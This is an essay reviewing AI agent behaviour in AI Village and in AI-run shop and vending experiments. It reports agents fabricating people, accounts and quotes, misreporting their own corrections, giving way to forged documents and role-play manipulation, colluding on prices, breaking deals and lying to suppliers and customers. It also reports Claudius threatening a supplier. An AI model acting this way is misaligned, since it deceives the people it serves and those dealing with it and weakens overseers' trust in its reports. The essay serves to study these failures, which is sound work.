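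Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that the agent might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it to leave the firewall alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 used therapeutic language, and Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed playing a game instead. Several agents pressed for ordinary checks before any repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a test download and a simulated software installation, and both succeeded. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections it had found were normal behaviour for a firewall. The agent then announced it was "formally retracting" its theory of a hostile adversary. It installed Hyphanet that afternoon and used it to publish the retraction.

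AI Village says the talk took nine minutes. The Claude-written summary puts the retraction at around 17:04, an hour after the operators' opening message, so the nine minutes may cover only the agent's first concession. Even an hour is a short time in which to give up a belief that had occupied the agent for weeks.

At the end of that day, the agent's memory contained the full correction, which was still there a week later. The agent also accepted the Village's goals again, but it was no better at achieving them because it kept misclicking. It now attributed its failures to bugs instead of an adversary.

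It is less clear how long the correction lasted after that. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile from November 2026 written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, states that the retraction "didn't hold for long", without giving a date. The profile's examples from that month concern broken tools, not an enemy. The agent reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its testing method was flawed. Twice it panicked that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list. The profile adds that some of the agent's difficulties with typing and the browser were real, but that it blamed the tool before checking. The talk therefore seems to have stopped the agent from believing in an adversary for at least a week, but left its older habit of blaming tools in place.

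Changing its assignment increased its output more. From July its goal was to write fiction, which needed few accurate clicks, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled the publishing. It wrote thousands of chapters and, by 6 November, more than 4,400 poems, though many had duplicate titles and one was rewritten at least 23 times.

Nobody can say which part of the intervention worked. The operators had told the agent that it was struggling, fifteen colleagues disagreed with it at once, and two tests contradicted its theory. The Village also had no second Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison that held the same beliefs but received no help.

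### How a misclick becomes an adversary

The belief could grow because each failure affected how the agent interpreted the next. Suppose the agent clicks just beside a button and nothing happens. It blames the platform instead of its aim. When it consolidates its memory, it records the fault, perhaps under a memorable name, without mentioning the click. Its next session starts with a prompt that lists known faults, so it expects more of them. When another click misses, the failure seems to confirm the note, and the agent adds an entry to the list.

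An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the platform being broken, and treats each failed click as twice as likely on a broken platform as on a working one. Ten failures multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the agent now favours a broken platform by about 10 to 1. The error is in the factor of two. An agent that aims badly will miss just as often on a working platform, so the failures are no evidence either way and the odds should not change. But an agent that attributes every miss to the platform in its notes never learns how badly it aims.

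A good test's result depends on which explanation is true. If a download succeeds 95% of the time on an open network and 5% of the time on a blocked one, a success divides the odds that the network is blocked by 19. Two independent successes divide them by 361, which turns odds of 10 to 1 in favour into about 36 to 1 against. Two simple commands can outweigh weeks of failed clicks, provided the agent accepts beforehand that a success would count against its theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't accepted that beforehand with its search.

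An observer can break the cycle at the first step by looking at where the agent clicked. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* advises researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots. A second agent or a person can also repeat the action. These checks can also show that a complaint is justified, as some are. Gemini's terminal had a fault in 2025, and on the day of the talk some Village agents had lost access to GitHub because of account bans.

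*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives causal evidence for the memory step from a game experiment with agents that learned by writing notes. Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders in its group, although it knew how to get more blocks by shattering rocks. It had wrongly written in its notes that the action for placing blocks couldn't stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, its score for the tallest tower rose significantly.

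Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from its correction, probably because it had less unused skill. Agent 7 could place blocks as soon as its notes no longer contained advice against it, while Gemini still had to hit the button.

### How the belief reached the Claude agents

Other agents read Gemini's reports in the chat and could copy them into their own memories. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude agents, which they regard as usually the most stable in the Village, gradually adopt Gemini's claim that the platform was broken. The reports were confident and full of technical terms such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". The Claude agents came to trust the reports over what they saw on their own screens, and stopped attempting tasks they could have done.

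This is premature abandonment with an unusual cause. An observer who looked only at the idle agent would probably miss that cause, because the agent's log might contain a teammate's warning but no failed attempt. Once several agents repeat the warning, each can take the others' agreement as confirmation, even if all of them got it from Gemini. At one point the agents convinced themselves that the staff hadn't spoken to them for two months. Other mistaken framings have entered a team's notes in a similar way. One is the "pressure campaign", which floomf2653's *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* traces to GLM-5.2.

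Kozobarich and Horwitz treat this as a risk for any system in which agents build on one another's work, because a distorted view in one model's notes can compound as others adopt it. But they describe their essay as far from rigorous. They don't count the tasks that the Claude agents abandoned or name the Claude versions involved, and a difficult interface could have made some of those agents give up even without Gemini's influence.

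In June 2026 the Claude agents instead helped to talk Gemini out of its belief. This is not enough to conclude that newer Claude versions resist such beliefs better, because the operators had just told the Claude agents that Gemini was struggling and asked them to stay true to what they thought was real. Agents from other families were also disputing Gemini's story.

### Gemini 3 Pro's suspicion

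Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro and complained like a soldier, whereas its predecessor had written as a victim. It called managing its inbox a "war of attrition" and deleting text a "scorched earth" tactic. When Binksmith politely asked the agents to stop pasting large blocks of data into the chat, Gemini 3 Pro recorded the request as an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT". It also suspected that it was in a test and that the year 2025 was simulated.

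Military language alone is weak evidence of suspicion, since an agent can call a task an "operation" and still do it well. How the agent responds to correction is better evidence. When Binksmith said that Gemini models were especially prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the faults. This was a sound way to settle the question, whatever the motive. The faults couldn't be reproduced, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted the result.

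But it wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and left out Binksmith's part. Its next session would start with the right conclusion about those bugs but no record that it had been wrong. An observer who checks only whether the false belief is gone from an agent's memory would count this as a full recovery. The notes should also show how the mistake came about, because the agent could use that information next time.

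### Who wrote the tone of the visible reasoning

Much of what makes these agents seem emotional comes from their visible reasoning, which their own models may not have written. Around the start of 2026, the visible thoughts of both Gemini agents took on a new, relaxed tone, with mild swearing and frequent use of the phrase "easy peasy". Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model was summarising the raw chain of thought. Some thoughts opened with remarks such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today", which look like a summariser repeating its instructions. Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw what they believe was the summariser's leaked prompt.

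If they are right, some of the most striking quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. During one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro congratulated DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the chat while its visible reasoning called them "smug bastards". Without the raw text, nobody can tell whether the agent was hiding resentment or a summariser had been told to sound lively.

The objection doesn't account for the belief in a hostile environment. Gemini expressed that belief in its chat messages, memory and manifesto, none of which the summariser wrote, and acted on it by neglecting its goal and going after the firewall. In this period the visible reasoning was calmer than the chat and often described problems as misclicks, so any distortion would have made Gemini look less troubled than its other writing did.

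Kozobarich and Horwitz wonder whether Gemini 2.5 Pro knew it was misclicking while it reported bugs, which would make the reports deceptive. Their evidence is the calm passages of its reasoning, but a summariser could have added the remark about a misclick there too.

### Panic and self-reproach outside the Village

Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced panicky text in a different scaffold. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes situations in which the model appeared to "simulate" panic while playing Pokémon. Its reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and for stretches it stopped using its pathfinding tool. Google calls this an observable correlation. The panic may not have caused the mistakes, since a dangerous moment in the game could produce both the alarmed text and the poor play.

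The model also held on to false beliefs in the game. It looked for a tea to give a thirsty guard, but the tea exists only in later remakes. False information in its context could lead it to strange strategies, such as letting its whole team faint to return to a healing centre, which cost it half its money. Google attributes such fixations partly to the way the agent set its goals and partly to a second Gemini instance that gave it guidance. No colleague or hostile system was involved, so the Village can't be the only cause of this habit.

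Ordinary users saw similar behaviour. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cites press reports from August 2025 of Gemini calling itself a failure and, in some cases, deleting a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Google said at the time that it was working on a fix.

To find out whether other models do the same, Soligo and colleagues gave nine models identical tasks and kept rejecting their answers. The models included Google's Gemini and its open model Gemma, and versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions. In the longest test, the user rejected seven answers in a row with a neutral "No, that's not right. Try again." Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

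Gemma 3 27B reached that level in over 70% of the longest conversations, while every non-Google model stayed below 1%. Repeated rejection raised Gemma's average score from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its worst replies were incoherent capitals and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote coherent but extreme apologies for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced little more than an "ugh", and GPT-5.2 stayed almost entirely technical.

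Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and a Claude model did the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the replies and came within one point of Claude's score 78% of the time, so bias in the judge is unlikely to account for such a large gap. A summariser can't account for it either, because Claude scored the replies directly. The test is narrow, with at most eight turns and no tools or lasting memory, and it covers model versions that are now old. It also can't show that other model families never produce such text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced some with the robot, and Soligo and colleagues note that Anthropic found signs of distress in Claude Opus 4.6 when its reasoning was in conflict.

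### What fine-tuning changed

Soligo and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training to find where the difference came from. They gave each model the opening of a reply to continue. Before post-training, the models were broadly alike. Afterwards, Gemma expressed more frustration, while Qwen and OLMo expressed less. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma expressed high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Google's post-training is therefore the likely source of Gemma's greater frustration, though the researchers had no access to its details and couldn't tell which part was responsible.

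Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible was also a win, cut its average score from 4.3 to 2, but about one reply in ten still showed strong negative emotion. Training it to imitate calm replies didn't help. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same question, did work. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to other kinds of question, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

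This kind of training might only teach a model to hide its frustration. Soligo and colleagues found that signals associated with negative emotion had also weakened in Gemma's middle layers. This is evidence that the training changed more than Gemma's wording, but it doesn't establish that Gemma felt anything before or after. The researchers leave open whether the original outbursts reflected coherent internal states, role-play or patterns learned from human writing. They also couldn't try the training on Gemini, so we don't know whether it would have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Village.

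The trained Gemma was much better at avoiding a spiral of frustration than at recovering from one. When the researchers started it partway through an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, and none of the models tested recovered consistently. A chatbot can escape such a state when the user opens a new conversation, but a long-running agent that has written its despair into its memory reads it again at the start of the next session.

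## Running a shop when customers and suppliers push back

An agent running a shop for someone else has to refuse some requests, because customers want lower prices, suppliers want higher ones, and the owner, who pays for every concession, isn't there to object. Language models tend to try to please the person they're talking to, because developers train them partly by rewarding replies that people like. This makes sense in an ordinary chat, where that person is also the one the model is meant to help. In a shop, the model talks to customers and suppliers but is meant to help the owner. It may receive hundreds of friendly requests from customers, while the owner's interests appear in only one line of its prompt. This can lead to accommodation, or giving way to what others ask at the expense of the assigned task.

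Small concessions can wipe out a thin margin. Suppose a shop buys a snack for $2.40 and sells it for $3.00, earning 60 cents. A 25% discount takes 75 cents off the price, so the shop loses 15 cents on each discounted sale. If 10 customers in 100 get the discount, the shop still makes $52.50. If 99 get it, the shop loses $14.25, and selling more snacks increases the loss. In general, if the margin is a fraction m of the list price and a share s of customers gets a discount d, the average profit per sale, as a fraction of the list price, is m − sd. Here m is 20% and d is 25%, so the shop loses money once more than 80% of its customers get the discount.

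### A month in Anthropic's office

A real shop offered almost exactly this discount. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, and employees could message it on Slack to ask for nearly anything. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesalers, so only the customers had a reason to push back.

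Employees talked Claudius into many discount codes, and it let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

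The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of tungsten cubes. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost, then sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It went on charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

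On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where nobody named Sarah worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke.

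Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Claudius returned to normal only because it accepted a second false story that explained the first. Eagerness to please probably wasn't the cause, since Claudius began by threatening the company that stocked its fridge.

### New tools and a lenient manager

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic also added two agents to the business. Clothius designed and sold custom merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently.

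| Change | Problem it addressed | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Required check of price and delivery time before a quote | Rash promises | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| Purchase cost always visible | Selling below cost | No separate result |
| Database of customers and orders | Losing track of past dealings | No separate result |
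| Links for payment in advance | Ordering goods for people who then don't pay | No separate result |
| Managing agent | Discounts and giveaways | Discounts down about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| Separate merchandise agent | One agent doing too many jobs | Many of its products made a decent profit |

By the end, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash, the AI manager. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred requests for leniency but granted about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic stopped this with firmer prompts.

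Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so it can't say how much each change contributed. The models had improved, the prompts were better, and the employees were getting tired of asking for deals.

Claudius still accepted claims too easily. During a vote to name the managing agent, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this, and after a further suggestion it announced that Mihir himself was now CEO. Seymour Cash was ready to fix a price in advance for a large purchase of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

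### Seventy journalists and one machine

Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test an AI-run vending machine in their office. According to the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and initially followed its rules strictly. When only a few journalists were in the chat, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

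The newspaper then gave nearly 70 people access to the agent. Over more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. A colleague cited a made-up company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

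The agent would probably have lost less money in an ordinary office. In this version, every purchase needed approval from the journalist writing the story. A manager trying to save money would presumably have rejected the PlayStation purchase.

The second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, ended the giveaway and resisted price cuts for a while. Then the reporter produced a fake company charter and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority. Claudius correctly warned Seymour that the minutes seemed fabricated, and Seymour demanded confirmation from a board member. After further discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision anyway, and everything was free again.

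A large group can defeat even a fairly robust agent. If each attempt at manipulation had a 1% chance of working, and 70 people made five attempts each, the probability of at least one success would be about 97% (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰). One success was enough to make everything in the machine free. Nobody could tell from the shop's final balance alone whether the agent had yielded once or to everyone.

A later agent did better against forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Andon's agent Vendo before a conference in June 2026. It refused to supply firearms and marijuana, and it wasn't swayed by a fake letter on hotel stationery. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.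 Lichtenberg doesn't name the model behind Vendo, so these results can't be attributed to any model family.

### Other models behind the counter

Other models also ran office machines in 2025. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers six models and more than 500 customers. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened. The report describes all of the agents as "very sycophantic," meaning they tried too hard to please.

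The examples name only Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Andon gives no results by model, so we can't tell from the examples whether some models were worse than others. The costliest concessions all involve Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the agent was selling everything for $1 during a "Happy Hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, and after he corrected the agent's first calculation, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

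The OpenAI models in the report invented things that would satisfy the person asking. GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and when an Andon employee doubted this, it gave the program's name and listed its inputs. When asked who made sure prices were fair, gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team of four and made up their names. In its reasoning, it wrote that it needed to avoid fabricating real names, then chose some. Andon writes that practically all the deception it found consisted of inventing something to please a customer.

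In these examples, Claude gave away money and GPT gave false assurances, but this may not reflect a difference between the families. Andon selected the examples, and Claudius had also invented a payment account. The machines were in different offices, where customers may have asked for different things. Most were at companies where many people enjoy fooling an AI, and Andon saw several attempts a day to fool each agent.

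### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon's next businesses had ordinary customers, rent and employees. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the shop sells games, tote bags and books about AI. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon formally employs. According to Petersson, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the shop first, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, the shop made 512 sales worth $17,194, and running the models cost $15,744. Its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent.

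Mona, the agent that runs Andon's café in Stockholm, used Gemini 3.1 Pro at first. Willison (2026) reports that in its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to use in fresh sandwiches. By early June the café had lost about $6,000 before fixed costs.

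Mona was easy to fool as well. A customer wrote that he had been given a 99% discount and asked how to use it. Mona told him to mention it to the barista, who could adjust the price by hand. Petersson says this sort of behaviour was partly why Andon replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, perhaps too hard. It refused to give free food to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought the trade would have been worthwhile. It also defended the café's opening hours by arguing that the café made no sales at other times, but the café had never been open then.

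The café's results improved modestly after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but this is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 is the better manager. Gemini had to open a new business while newspaper coverage made demand unpredictable, whereas GPT-5.5 took over an established café with trained staff and several months of sales records. Petersson acknowledges that conditions were too messy for a clear comparison. Comparing Luna with Mona would be even less fair, since a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm have different costs and customers. The Claude versions that ran the shop are also hard to compare, because each started with stock the previous one had ordered.

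### Suppliers who ask too much

The same readiness to agree can make an agent a poor buyer. Andon Labs notes that even the honest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 try to charge as much as they can. An agent that accepts the first quote may lose more money than one that hands out discounts, because it overpays for every item it sells.

Two models from late 2025 dealt with suppliers very differently. GPT-5.1 overpaid for its stock and paid suppliers in advance, which is risky when they can go out of business. Andon suspected that it trusted its environment too much. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to recognise a reasonable wholesale price. It tended to look for a cheap supplier at the start, and if it couldn't find one, it kept searching or bargaining where other models gave up and paid. Gemini models aren't always tough traders, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro ordered too much for the café and honoured the 99% discount.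 But it was dealing with real people there, and a model that judges prices well may still be bad at judging people's claims.

A newer version of a model can be a worse buyer than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and when competing with other agents, it kept the price of Coke high even after sales had stopped.

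This surprised Andon because Opus 4.8 was otherwise the stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, reports that Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests but was somewhat less robust in several settings where it worked as an agent, for instance against instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it was working with.

Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a part of Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, because that part had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Petersson thinks this is enough to explain the poor score. It would also explain why, as Andon found, Opus 4.8 had stopped lying about refunds. If both explanations are right, Opus 4.7 had learned to bargain hard and to deceive partly from the same training.

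But Andon's own experiment suggests that memory was a second cause. Opus 4.8 did much better when the researchers lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At Max it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so it filled its context window faster and compressed its memory more than twice as often. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Even at High, it did worse than Opus 4.7, so memory probably accounts for part of the gap and the missing training for some of the rest.

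### Whether helpfulness training is the cause

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Andon has a similar view of its own agents. Neither company has tested this by comparing an agent trained to be helpful with an otherwise identical one that wasn't. The strength of this explanation therefore depends on whether other causes could explain the same mistakes, and on what happened when somebody fixed those causes.

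The agents' mistakes had little to do with poor arithmetic. The agent that sold $50,000 of credit multiplied 50 by 1,000 correctly but treated a debt to the customer as an investment in the shop. The Happy Hour agent didn't think to calculate the cost of its offers until someone asked whether it could afford them. It then worked out that the goods would cost about $493,345 against $40 in revenue. Anthropic's required price check helps with this because it makes the agent look at the cost before answering a customer.

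Missing tools are a better explanation for the metal cubes, since Claudius couldn't easily see what it had paid. They also explain how a customer who copied an Andon employee's Slack profile got an agent to offer MacBooks for $5. The agent saw only names, so it would have struggled to tell the two people apart even if it had been suspicious. The sale failed only because a human had to approve the purchase. But an agent doesn't need to know an item's cost to see that giving it away makes no profit, and the newsroom's second version still ended up charging nothing even though it used the improved set-up.

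Forgetting probably contributed too. Claudius brought back discounts a few days after abolishing them, which looks like forgetting. Anthropic and Andon suggested that the newsroom agent lost track of its goals as its context window filled with conversation. A customer database might help, but no published result isolates its effect. Forgetting also doesn't explain why Seymour Cash accepted minutes that Claudius had just identified as fake.

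The customers' skill also affects how well an agent does. This weakens the evidence from phase two, when Claudius's results improved as employees lost interest in tricking it. An agent that looks robust after a year in the same office may just have customers who have stopped trying to trick it. Still, some of the worst concessions took no skill to get, such as the 99% discount that the café's customer got with a single sentence.

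The results of two of the fixes favour the helpfulness explanation. Refunds and store credits rose when the managing agent cut discounts, as one would expect if the agents were inclined to be generous and had lost only one way of doing it, though refunds might also have risen because the shop was selling more. Andon also found that an agent was better at resisting customers' requests after Andon's staff or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal. Such a reminder puts someone who speaks for the owner into the conversation without giving the agent any new tool or skill.

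The explanation fails in other cases. An agent eager to please would have sold the Irn-Bru, since the sale would have made both the customer and the owner happy. Later Claude models, also trained as assistants, refused refunds and lied for profit in Vending-Bench, where the prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success. So helpfulness training doesn't always make a model generous to customers. It may instead make the model try to satisfy whoever's wishes are most prominent in its context. That would be the customer in an office shop and the operator in Vending-Bench. If so, a good shopkeeper doesn't need to be less helpful, but it has to keep in mind whom it is working for.

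Andon has since developed a way to test such explanations. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's history, and runs the copy as a simulation with different models. Petersson describes a trial based on an incident in June 2026, when the Gemini radio station played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Gemini's reasoning sometimes mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but the agent still played it.

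Developers probably train models more directly to refuse offensive songs than to refuse discounts. But researchers could use the same method to replay the 99% discount email to all four models, with and without a reminder of the owner's interests. That would separate the model's behavior from the café's circumstances, which swapping Gemini for GPT-5.5 in the real café couldn't do.

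## Competing in a market: price agreements, broken deals and lies

An agent that runs the only shop in a building loses money mostly by giving in to people. If it has competitors nearby, it can also make money by agreeing with them to charge customers more. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena can make such agreements because they can email one another. Andon Labs scores each agent individually, so each has a reason to make deals and a reason to break them.

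### What to count in the emails

Collusion is an agreement between competing sellers to hold prices up or divide the market, for instance by letting one sell the water and the other the snacks. In an email log, it appears as a proposal followed by an acceptance. The observer then has to check the price records to see whether the sellers kept the agreement, because one that nobody keeps costs customers nothing. Proposals and acceptances are also worth counting separately, because a single count of cartel members hides which models proposed the agreements. In the Arena games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, Claude Fable 5 proposed price agreements while Claude Opus 4.8 only accepted them.

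Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 once replied to an invitation, "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices." In its private reasoning, it planned to match its rivals' higher prices because that would probably earn all the sellers the most. American law generally allows competitors to match each other's prices if each decides alone, so this isn't collusion as defined here. Customers would still pay about as much as under a cartel, but a search of the emails alone would find only the refusal.

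Defection means breaking an agreement while the other side still relies on it. In the log, it appears as a price below the agreed floor with no earlier message ending the deal. Customers benefit from this defection because it lowers prices. The number of broken price deals therefore measures how far other agents can trust a model to keep its agreements, and is little evidence of harm to the public.

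Deception is harder to establish. Andon counts a false figure as a lie only if the log shows that the model knew it was false. A broken promise isn't necessarily a lie, since the agent may have changed its mind. To call it one, an observer needs reasoning from before the promise that shows the agent didn't intend to keep it. An agent that promises a customer a refund it never intends to send has lied, but ignoring the complaint is only a refusal.

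All these counts depend on how often the agent had the chance. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which alone would produce more collusion. Andon Labs therefore also compared the share of emails in which each model tried to coordinate, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

### Why a price floor breaks

In July 2026, Andon ran an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026) describes one of their deals. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

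A simplified version with two sellers shows why a single cent matters. Suppose that customers want 100 bottles a day, buy from whichever machine is cheaper, and split evenly when the prices are equal. This is close to how the Arena works, since Andon Labs writes that its customers almost always choose the cheapest option. At $2.15 a seller earns 65 cents a bottle, and at $2.14 it earns 64. One seller's daily profit then depends on both prices:

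| | Rival charges $2.15 | Rival charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $2.15 | 50 × $0.65 = $32.50 | $0 |
| Seller charges $2.14 | 100 × $0.64 = $64.00 | 50 × $0.64 = $32.00 |

Charging $2.14 earns the seller more whatever the rival does. It almost doubles the seller's profit if the rival keeps the deal, and it saves the seller from earning nothing if the rival breaks it. The rival faces the same choice, and the same reasoning applies again at $2.14, $2.13 and so on, until both charge a cent or two more than cost and neither makes more than a dollar a day. With three equal sellers the temptation to undercut is stronger, because each earns only $21.67 a day under the deal and could still earn $64 by breaking it.

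A deal can survive if breaking it leads to large enough losses later. If the cheated rival only matches the price of $2.14 the next day, each seller then earns $32 a day, 50 cents less than under the deal. The cheat gained an extra $31.50 on the first day, so it would take 63 days to lose that gain. If the rival instead cuts its price almost to cost, the cheat earns about $32 a day less than under the deal and loses its gain in one day. That punishment hurts the rival just as much, so the rival has to be willing to carry it out. The threat also weakens towards the end of the simulated year, because nobody can punish an undercut on the last day.

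Opus 5 chose the weak response. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same TechCrunch article, reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but added that it wouldn't report Sol to head office because Sol's conduct was competitive and not fraudulent. Then it matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management that Opus 5 had broken the agreement, and demanded a fine, disqualification or both.

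Sol clearly broke the price agreement when it undercut the floor. Its speed suggests that it had already planned to do this when it proposed the floor, which would make the proposal deceptive too. Only Sol's reasoning from before the proposal could show whether it had.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, early 2026

Older Claude models behaved better. Andon Labs quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, reasoning that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." Andon says the change began with Claude Opus 4.6.

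In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, a site about Claude, Opus 4.6 recruited all three into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote afterwards. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also deliberately misdirected its competitors and took advantage of GPT-5.2 running out of stock.

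It also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got a 40% price cut as a result. In fact, it had bought from other suppliers, and it placed only one more order with this one. It also cited rival quotes of 50 to 80 cents for crisps, which Claude World reports appeared nowhere in the simulation.

Inc. describes how Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. The model recognised the risk of bad reviews, but reasoned that every dollar mattered and that processing the refund would take time. The sum was trivial for a business that ended a typical solo year with about $8,000. Opus 4.6 went on to refuse many more refunds and, looking back on its year, listed this among its key strategies.

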